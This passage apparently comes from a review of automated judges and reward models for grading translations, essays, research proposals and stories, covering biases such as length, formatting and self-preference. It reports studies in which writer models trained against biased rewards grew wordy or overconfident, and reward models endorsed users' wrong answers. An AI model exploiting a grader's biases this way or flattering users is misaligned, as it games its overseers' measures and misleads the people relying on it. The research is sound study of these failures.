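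| xCOMET-XXL (trained) | 58.3% | 18.3% | 36.4% |
| Original WMT annotators | 42.7% | 12.3% | 61.9% |

With 300 pairs, the sampling error is almost three points, so the trained xCOMET and the prompted GEMBA are tied at choosing the better translation. ORBIT's lead of about ten points over both is too large to be chance. But xCOMET dates from 2024 and was trained on MQM labels, while the linguists followed a newer protocol with five levels of severity. A developer can adapt a prompted grader to a new protocol by rewriting the prompt, but xCOMET would need new training data. The study didn't test MetricX, so it doesn't show how the best trained metrics compare with ORBIT.

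GEMBA didn't improve with a newer model. It chose the experts' preferred translation 60.7% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 58.7% with GPT-5.4. The quality of the worked examples in the prompt made more difference, at least for finding errors. On a measure that combines the last two columns of the table, GPT-5.2 scored 39.3 without examples and 37.0 with examples from the public WMT annotations. Only examples that several linguists had discussed and agreed on consistently improved the score.

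The original annotators' low scores suggest why. They marked only about an eighth of the errors that the experts marked, so they would often have found no errors in either translation and had no basis for choosing one, which probably explains how their agreement could fall below 50%. A metric trained on such labels would learn to overlook the same errors.

The experts agreed less on separate qualities than on overall scores. The third expert matched the others on 75.3% of pairs overall, but on 67.3% for accuracy and 70.0% for fluency. Fluency is the closest of these to style. GPT-5.2, given a detailed prompt and no worked examples, reached 65.3% on fluency, 4.7 points below the third expert.

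### An old metric against newer general models

To show that reward-model research overlooks metrics that already work well, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a trained 550-million-parameter metric from 2022, on hard translation pairs from a reward-model benchmark. The two general models in the table had the best published results on these pairs.

| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
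|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| Mean | 68.0% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

It is impressive that such a small model does best on translations into Chinese, and it would cost very little to run. But it does worst on translations into English, and its mean is four points below GPT-4o's. The models it was compared with were also general language models, so the result is little evidence about purpose-trained reward models.

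Gehrmann's other experiment gives stronger support for training. Models judged whether news articles supported everything in their summaries, using 7,793 summaries in several languages. A model fine-tuned on human answers to this question had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, while no prompted model exceeded 0.50, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with long reasoning. Gehrmann cautions that the trained model may owe part of its lead to quirks in the human labels, which the prompted models had no chance to learn.

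GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while two human raters agreed on only 73%. Yet both models were less accurate than a far older model trained for the task, so a developer who judged their reliability by how often they agreed would overestimate it.

### School essays and tests of originality

Essay scoring has a standard dataset from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition. It contains nearly 13,000 essays by American school students on eight questions, with marks from human raters. Researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a big disagreement as worse than a small one:

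κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, where w_ij = (i − j)²

O_ij is the number of essays that received mark i from the person and mark j from the machine, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. The penalty for being two marks off is four times the penalty for being one mark off.

Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, trained small neural networks on marked essays and reached an average of 0.761 on other essays answering the same questions. Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Automatically Score Proficiency of Written Essays?*, tested ChatGPT and Llama with four prompts on the same dataset, and both models did worse than the best trained scorers. Prompted models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is out of date.

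The trained scorers had learned from marked essays on the same question, which a teacher who sets a new question doesn't have. Jin and colleagues (2018) designed a scorer, TDNN, for this situation. First, a simple model trained on essays from other questions picks out the essays on the new question that look clearly good or clearly bad. A larger network then trains on those essays as if people had marked them. Any essay the simple model misjudges gives the network a wrong label, so the method depends on the simple model being right about the extremes.

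A prompted model avoids this problem because its prompt can include the new question and the marking guide. Unlike a trained scorer, however, it hasn't learned from the teachers' marks how strict they are, and the prompted judges in Sunkavalli's study differed widely in severity.

Psychologists have a similar scoring problem with the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick. People rate the originality of each answer. Older software scored an answer by how distant its meaning was from the object's, so a nonsensical answer could score well. Organisciak and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Semantic Distance*, instead fine-tuned language models on human ratings, using about 27,000 answers from nine earlier studies. The best model's scores correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.12 to 0.26 for the older software. The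 fine-tuned models also did better than prompted ones, including GPT-4, and worked well on objects not in their training data.

This is the best evidence that a model can learn to score a kind of creativity from human ratings. But the answers are usually a few words long, and the raters judged only their originality. Using a brick as a doorstop is a common idea regardless of who reads it, whereas someone judging a story with an original premise and clichéd prose has to decide how much each matters.

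### Research proposals

Judging a research proposal requires predicting whether the work would succeed and deciding how much it would matter if it did. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested prompted models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched an experienced researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models scored close to chance, some below it.

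The test has only 92 pairs, so guessing has a standard error of about five points, and the real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Fable 5's 60% is therefore only narrowly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong general models, had scores consistent with guessing, which suggests that general ability isn't enough for this task.

The 77% agreement among people covers only the clearer cases. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each. They had about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least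 two points apart on a five-point scale. Experts comparing two randomly chosen proposals would agree much less often.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

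Two weaknesses help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, although the benchmark averages over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to the question that prompted each proposal. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well the proposals answered it, even though the models had been instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

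Worked examples were no substitute for training. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, and the models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. The task may also have been harder because Opus 4.6 filtered the proposals for quality before the researchers saw them, which may have removed most of the differences that a language model can easily detect.

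### Learning from citations

The TASTE study didn't test a trained judge, and its 92 pairs would be far too few to train one. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got enough pairs by using citations as labels. They paired papers from the same field and period, counted the one with clearly more citations as better, and collected 720,341 training pairs. Their judge reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and chooses one. During training, it answers each pair several times, and the training reinforces the answers that match the citation record.

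On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. Prompted GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, a difference within sampling error. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, and the trained model did better on mathematics and physics. Training also raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3%, which makes training attractive for judging many papers cheaply.

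A judge's answer counts as correct only if it chooses the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. The 5.3% means that its choice nearly always depended on the order of the two papers, so much of its improvement must have come from depending less on it.

The larger trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended, so it had learned something more lasting than which topics were popular in a particular year. Still, citations have the same weakness as Reddit votes, because they depend on fashion, the size of a field and the authors' fame as well as the quality of the idea. A judge that predicts citations well might not satisfy the researchers who made the TASTE labels.

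### A trained reward model for peer reviews

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, needed a reward for training a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. They rejected prompted judges because of position bias and because repeated judgments of the same pair varied. Instead they used POLAR-7B, a reward model trained to tell whether two texts came from the same language model or from different ones. Given a human review as a reference, it gives a higher score to a new review that resembles it more closely. The researchers compressed its score s before using it:

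r = 2 × tanh(s / 10)

This keeps the reward between −2 and 2, so one extreme score can't dominate the training. Fixed rules added rewards for including the required sections, searching the literature and citing only papers the search found.

The study makes it possible to compare POLAR's scores with people's preferences. Annotators compared each system's reviews with reviews by people.

| System | POLAR score | Share of comparisons won against human reviews |
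|---|---|---|
| InternReviewer | −0.91 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% |
| Qwen3 30B, the model InternReviewer started from | −2.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.26 | 25% |

POLAR and people ranked the four systems that had not trained on POLAR's scores in the same order. Training on those scores raised InternReviewer's POLAR score far above GPT-5.2's, but people preferred GPT-5.2's reviews slightly more often. The win rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per system, so 85% and 90% may differ by a single review. Even so, a gain of 1.45 points on POLAR came with a rise of only five percentage points in the win rate. The study also tested authors' replies to reviews, and there both people and POLAR ranked the trained system first.

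A more basic problem with scoring a review by its resemblance to a human one is that annotators preferred the reviews by GPT-5.2, InternReviewer and Qwen3 to the human reviews in at least 80% of comparisons. A perfect copy of the human review would presumably have received the highest POLAR score and lost most of those comparisons. The reward is steadier than a prompted judge's verdict, but it measures only part of what people wanted.

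### Applying these results to stories

Reference texts are of little use for judging fiction, because a story about a shopping list is no better for resembling another story about the same list. In translation they are more useful, since a departure from a good human version may well be an error. The method that did best on single passages at WMT and POLAR's method both rely on references, so neither suits fiction. A grader of stories needs to learn from preferences, scores or critiques instead.

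Marking specific faults is easier to transfer from translation to fiction. An editor can underline a cliché or a repeated explanation in story B much as a linguist underlines a mistranslation, and the copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study overlapped considerably in the passages they marked. Adding up those marks to get a score doesn't transfer, because a translation with no errors is a good one, but a story with no faults can still be dull, and readers may love one that has several.

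The careful methods behind the best labels should also transfer to stories. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers' discussions to find out why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct most of these disagreements, and readers of stories also miss things. But another 23% came from different expectations about how the research would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Two readers who understand story A equally well can likewise disagree about whether its unexplained list is a strength, and a longer discussion or a stricter marking guide may not change either reader's mind.

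## Does training remove bias or replace it?

Training can greatly reduce a bias that developers target, but it often leaves other biases in place and sometimes produces the opposite bias. Repeating a judgment reduces noise but not bias.

Suppose one judge picks the better of two stories on 80% of runs and makes its errors at random. The majority vote of three runs is right about 90% of the time, and the majority vote of eleven is right about 98.8% of the time. A second judge always picks the longer story, which happens to be the better one in 80% of pairs. The two judges are equally accurate on a single run, but after eleven runs the second is still right on only 80% of pairs. Given the two shopping-list stories, it picks story B, the longer one, every time.

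Scores behave the same way. If a judge's scores are wrong by b on average and vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

error = b² + σ² / n

If b and σ are both one point, the error is 2 for one run and 1.09 for eleven, and more runs can't bring it below 1.

An error that is the same for every text is easy to remove. Sunkavalli compared essay judges' scores with human marks on a small sample and corrected each judge for its average severity. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Most of the gain took only 30 to 100 human-marked essays. A bonus for length or polish differs from text to text, so subtracting a constant doesn't remove it.

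### Length and formatting

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested prompted and trained judges on the same biases in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They used pairs of chatbot responses for which people had recorded a preference. A language model rewrote the worse response to add one feature, such as length, attractive formatting or a confident tone, and rewrote the better response to reduce it. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which response was better. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

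| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11% | 22% | 6% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 41% | 22% | 18% |
| Selene 8B | Fine-tuned judge | 24% | 48% | 44% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 51% | 53% | 68% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | Scalar reward model | 13% | 22% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | Scalar reward model | 38% | 35% | 21% |

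Skywork built its reward model on Qwen3 8B, so the two Qwen3 rows give the closest comparison. The reward model was much less sensitive to length and to a confident tone, but just as sensitive to formatting. Zhou and colleagues credit Skywork's large, carefully filtered preference data. The fine-tuned judges did worst on formatting and tone, so training a judge to write verdicts does not by itself protect against these biases.

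Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal these differences. The Llama reward model in the table and a Skywork model of the same size were both right on 83% of the original pairs. Across all the biases tested, the Llama model's correct verdicts became wrong 23% of the time, compared with 11% for the Skywork model.

The responses came from general chatbot use, and the test treats the added features as irrelevant. Polish is part of what a judge of literary style should assess, so these figures don't transfer directly to fiction. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of prompted judges, avoids part of this problem by comparing each judge's preference for length with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured them 2 points less. When people called a pair a tie but the judges didn't, the judges picked the longer response 69% of the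 time.

Some prompted judges show less length bias when they reason before giving a verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers and padded the worse response. Qwen3 4B kept its verdict 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. A detailed marking scheme may help more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges showed no length bias when they marked exam answers with such a scheme. But nearly all of the scheme's benefit came from its official answer, which a story doesn't have.

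### When the correction goes too far

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have corrected for it so strongly that their models now penalise length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and either a concise correct answer of about 171 words or a padded one of about 477. A model without length bias would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model preferred the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

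The researchers could reduce both versions of the bias without retraining. They found the direction p in a model's internal state h that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This method narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers and lowered accuracy on a general benchmark by less than one percentage point. It failed to correct the models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because removing that tendency also removed useful information. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models endorsed the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

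Zhou and colleagues' remedy may also overcorrect. They trained judges on extra pairs in which the worse response always had the biased feature. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct verdicts that the added features overturned fell from 31% to 9%, with similar results on general benchmarks. But the model was then right on 84% of the altered pairs and only 77% of the originals. A judge that ignored formatting should do about equally well on both, so this one may have learned to penalize the features, which always accompanied the worse response in the test too. Some of the difference may come from the filter, which kept only altered pairs that a strong model could judge correctly.

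### AI prose and a judge's own family

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and machine ratings of stories on eleven dimensions of creativity. People rated stories by humans and by language models nearly equally, with significant differences on only two dimensions, both favouring the machine stories. The LLM judge favoured the machine stories on all eleven, although the prompt did not identify the writers.

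Whether a judge's preference for AI prose counts as bias depends on which readers it is compared with. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the language model's story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of their ratings. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that expert readers preferred human writing to prompted imitations of famous authors in 83% of cases, while lay readers preferred the AI versions.

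Favouritism towards a judge's own writing is also hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. The bias was about 8% smaller when judges could see the models' names, so hiding the names is little help. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias either. Judges can also favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found this preference in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models.

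Reward models have a milder version of this bias. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models scored eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. *One Bias After Another* correlated rewards with how typical each text was of a particular language model's style. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles. No experiment here compared the favouritism of prompted judges and reward models on the same texts.

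### Rubrics learned from expert writing

A developer can also teach a prompted judge what experts value without retraining it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed sections from good research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the expert's original, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. When the judges used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to generate for each section, the machine-written version scored higher every time.

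Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. They rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for deliberately leaving things out. To correct this, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.6, repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics. In each round, it received the scores of the expert and machine-written sections and information on where the rubrics had failed. On papers held out from this process, the expert sections went from 4.2 points behind the machine-written ones to 2.8 points ahead within five rounds. The new rubrics favoured careful selection and brevity over coverage, and they also reversed the judges' original preference on test papers.

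This method falls between prompting and training. The judge's weights stay the same, but its instructions come from examples of expert work, and only 52 sections were enough to produce them. The experts didn't have to grade anything because the method assumes that their published text is better than the machine's.

With that assumption, the grader may learn to recognise human authorship rather than quality, which is also a risk with the edited paragraphs used to train the Writing Quality Reward Model. The researchers told Kimi to look for real differences in quality and avoid "superficial tells". In a test of the rubrics, experts outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers but by only 0.37 on poorly written ones, which suggests that the rubrics measure more than authorship. The rubrics still need a capable judge. Even with tuned rubrics, Qwen3.5 27B scored machine-written story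 continuations half a point above the authors' own.

### Asking for the "more creative" story

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its prose more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) suspected that it might also make the model favour predictable prose as a judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, they tested this on successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. None of the versions had been trained specifically to grade, so all of them count as prompted judges.

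Training made the models' stories easier for a model from the other family to predict, by 7–9% per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr. It had very little effect on their judging. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable one exceeded the raw model's by even one percentage point. But with only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

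A simpler check, in which the judges chose between a story and the same words in random order, gave a more worrying result. The table shows how often they chose the intact story.

| Version | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitating example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48% | 98% |
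| Zephyr, raw model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 versions mostly answered "A" whichever text came first. The middle version of Zephyr confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it rated how unusual the text was instead of how creative, which would favor scrambled words.

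These are small models, and the study read their verdicts from the probabilities of "A" and "B" without letting them reason first, so a current frontier model may well pass the same check. The failure also appeared only on scrambled text, and the same judges gave varied verdicts on real pairs. Still, anyone who uses a judge for creativity can easily run the check with the exact wording of their prompt. A scalar reward model receives no instructions, so it can't misinterpret the word "creative" in them, but it also can't score creativity separately from general quality on request.

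Training also changed how the judges responded to length. The Zephyr and OLMo-2 judges both increasingly favoured longer stories when asked which was more creative. When asked which was better, the Zephyr judges still increasingly favoured longer stories, but the OLMo-2 judges increasingly favoured shorter ones.

### Bunched scores and halo effects

Fine-tuned judges bunch their scores near the top of the scale as much as general models do. Girrbach and colleagues had both kinds rate responses from 1 to 10, in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one response. Selene 8B, a judge built on a Llama model, gave both responses the same score in 45% of pairs, compared with 23% for a general Llama model of the same size. Among the larger models, Selene 70B gave tied scores in 34% of pairs and Qwen2.5 70B in 44%. The researchers didn't test scalar reward models, whose scores have no upper limit.

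Scores can also bunch because the rubric is too easy. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a prompted judge gave several systems' teaching materials nearly full marks on some criteria. Teachers' written comments described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, but their numerical ratings didn't clearly separate the systems either.

When a judge scores several qualities, one overall impression can affect them all. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. A reader moved by the ending of story B might also overrate its prose and structure. But a good writer often does several things well, so scores can rise together without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore estimated how strongly the scores for different qualities moved together after accounting for each essay's overall quality.

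The twelve prompted judges showed a halo effect, but Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was stronger than in trained human raters. An initial comparison had suggested that it might be, but the result reversed when people and judges scored the same essays on the same scale. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for the same reason, so scoring its five qualities takes five calls per story instead of one.

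Neither study tested whether training a judge on separate human scores for each quality reduces the halo effect. An ordinary scalar reward model gives only one overall score, so a developer can't tell how much of a story's reward came from its ending.

### How trained models inherit bias

A reward model can learn a bias from its labels even if no reader consciously holds it. Suppose a reward model trained on the original LitBench pairs, 65% of which the longer story had won, could detect only which story was longer. The Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when it gave the longer story a lead of

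log(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

and the average loss would fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.65. Training therefore rewards the model for using length, whether the extra words made the stories better or readers simply upvoted longer posts. The labels alone can't separate these explanations if length and quality go together. The same applies to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats as sources of bias alongside length.

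Other biases come from the base model. A reward model starts as a language model that has learned which texts are common and which features tend to occur together, and preference training adjusts this knowledge without replacing it. This would explain why reward models favour their own base model's writing, and why Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed more with each other when they shared the same pretraining. A fine-tuned judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts has a third source of bias, because it can copy GPT-4's biases along with its good judgments.

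### Training a writer against a biased score

A repeatable error does the most damage when developers use the score to train another model. Random errors make training less stable, but they favour different texts each time and largely cancel out over thousands of updates. A bonus for length pushes every update toward longer texts. Even if the model struggles to produce a better plot, it can still add paragraphs, and training will reinforce this for as long as it raises the reward.

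*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared small language models trained against different rewards. LLM judges gave the highest scores to the one trained against a general-purpose reward model, but human annotators ranked it low and complained that it was wordy. The prompted judges evidently shared enough of the reward model's bias toward length to miss the problem, so a second automated judge is a weak safeguard if it has the same bias.

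Correcting one bias can also shift the pressure elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Lamparth and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred when λ was 0, so the penalty caused both. They also prove that a test on a fixed set of texts can't always show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature. None of 30 published papers on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to tell. They recommend training or selecting outputs with the corrected reward, then checking those outputs for several biases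 at once.

Rubrics learned from experts have the same weakness. *Aligning Autoresearch* used them to train Qwen3.5 27B to continue stories, and in a small blind comparison the researchers preferred its continuations to the untrained model's by 19 to 1. But training increased the model's average sentence from 13 words to 27, while the original authors averaged 17. The researchers added a second reward, which ordinary code calculated, for matching the authors' sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation. The average then fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed the same.

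## When readers disagree, whose standard does a judge learn?

On a subjective quality, a judge that prefers story A when the label favours story B may have judged poorly or may only have different taste. An accuracy score counts both as errors.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose each reader independently gives the majority view on 85% of story pairs. Two readers agree when both give the majority view or both give the minority view:

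0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

Two readers therefore agree on 74.5% of pairs. A judge that always gives the majority view matches a single reader's label 85% of the time, which is the highest score possible for a judge that works only from the texts. It agrees with readers more often than they agree with each other because it never takes the minority side, and this doesn't make it a better reader than they are.

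The ceiling rises when several readers label each pair. When three such readers vote, the result matches the majority view 93.9% of the time, so the same judge would score 93.9% against those labels. This is one reason not to compare scores on LM Arena, where each label is a single vote, with scores on a benchmark that uses a panel.

Developers can usually measure how often two readers agree, but not what share of all readers holds the majority view. If two readers agree on a share a of pairs, the best possible score against single labels lies between a and

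(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If readers agree 74.5% of the time, the ceiling could be anywhere from 74.5% to 85%. It is 85% when every pair splits readers in the same proportion, and 74.5% when readers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

The 85% can also arise in two ways. Every reader may give the minority view on a random 15% of pairs, or 15% of readers may consistently want something different from a story. In both cases, two randomly chosen readers would agree 74.5% of the time. But a judge given each reader's identity could match up to 100% of the labels in the second case and only 85% in the first. Showing the same readers some of the pairs twice would distinguish the two cases.

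In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why people disagree about chatbot responses, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers read a sample of 50 disagreements from each dataset. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Aesthetic taste contributed to 14% and 22%, including one over a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6), but most of the disagreement doesn't look like carelessness.

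### Shared perceptions, different priorities

Two judges can disagree because they see different things in a text or because they value the same things differently. *JudgeProfile*, a paper from Meta and three universities, tries to separate these causes. In the study, 21 prompted judges chose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs. They also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. Each attribute comparison was a separate call, repeated with the responses in the opposite order, which made 182.7 million calls.

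The main analysis excludes two very small models that chose whichever response was shown second about 80% of the time, and any attribute comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, the judges split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a stable answer found the first more insightful.

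The average hides large differences between attributes. The table shows some of the attributes most relevant to writing, and two about correctness, for judges that chose different winners.

| Attribute | Agreement between the two judges | Share of comparisons in which both gave a stable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 94% | 16% |
| Creativity | 92% | 19% |
| Storytelling quality | 92% | 13% |
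| Originality | 82% | 24% |
| Fluency | 74% | 14% |
| Original phrasing | 69% | 22% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66% | 11% |
| Factual accuracy | 64% | 16% |

When judges pick different winners, they agree more about creativity than about facts. This is probably because disputes over facts often lead to different verdicts, so these pairs contain more of them. Across all pairs, agreement on factual accuracy was 85%. Disputes about creativity seem to have influenced the verdict less, probably because most of the texts were chatbot answers, not stories.

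A more serious limitation, shown in the last column, is that when the judges chose different winners, both gave a stable answer in only 22% of comparisons across all 87 attributes. Using each judge's first answer, stable or not, lowered agreement from 85.9% to 69.5%. The overall verdicts were not filtered for stability, because each judge gave them in only one order. When the researchers used single answers for both attributes and verdicts, on the same pairs, the judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of winners. The paper's "hidden consensus" is therefore limited to differences clear enough for both judges to detect in either order.

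A small test with people showed a similar pattern. Seven raters judged 23 pairs, and two raters agreed on the winner 62.1% of the time and on attributes 92.3% of the time. But the researchers had picked the pairs, nearly all because LLM judges disagreed about the winner, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. The raters also chose a winner first, which may have influenced their answers about attributes. The test shows that people can agree about a text's qualities and still prefer different texts, but not how often this happens.

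To measure priorities, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choice from its own attribute comparisons:

P(first response wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in the first response, −1 if it found more in the second, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. Each weight w measures how much the attribute counts, b allows for a general lean towards the first or second response, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

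Suppose two judges agree that story A is more restrained and story B is more moving. The first judge gives restraint a weight of 1.5 and emotional force a weight of 0.5, so its chance of choosing A is σ(1.5 − 0.5), or 73%. The second judge reverses the weights, so its chance of choosing A is 27%, even though it read both stories the same way as the first.

Each judge's fitted weights were stable. Fits on two separate halves of the data correlated between 0.91 and 0.99, after a standard correction for the smaller samples. Between different judges, the average correlation was only 0.61. Judges with identical priorities would have shown a correlation of about 0.94, so estimation error can't explain the difference. The judges also still differed when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to one shared set of attribute comparisons. In that fit, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than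 correctness, and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, gave following instructions more weight than correctness.

The formula adds up attributes using fixed weights, and it predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. A judge may value humour in a comic story and penalise it in a tragic one, which a single weight can't represent. Differences in how judges perceive the attributes also matter. Replacing a judge's attribute comparisons with another judge's reduced the formula's accuracy to 74%, while replacing its weights reduced it to 80%. The two replacements aren't equally large changes, so these results don't show whether perception or weighting matters more.

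### How a judge acquires its priorities

Training a grader on pooled labels gives it one set of priorities. Suppose 60 readers in 100 share the first judge's weights and 40 share the second's. About 55% of their labels will favour story A. A scalar reward model that learned this perfectly would give A a lead of 0.19 and rank it first on every run. Its verdict is more consistent than the readers' because training has settled whether restraint or emotional force matters more. When the two groups prefer different stories, the model's ranking usually matches the majority's.

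A prompted judge also weights some criteria more heavily than others, but the developer didn't choose those weights. If a prompt lists restraint and emotional force as criteria, which one counts more when they conflict depends on the model. The developer can state which matters more, though the model may not apply the instruction as intended. In *JudgeProfile*, six criteria chosen to match a dataset's labels moved three judges' weights closer to those that best fitted the labels, but moved a fourth judge's further away. Refitting the weights directly gives the developer more control and works with a few hundred labels or fewer.

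Real reward models don't reliably show a developer that readers are split, as the small lead of 0.19 would in principle. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Skywork and Nemotron, two large public reward models, were no better at separating divisive pairs from agreed ones. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority verdict didn't solve the problem.

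A prompted judge was just as decisive. The table shows how often it named a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
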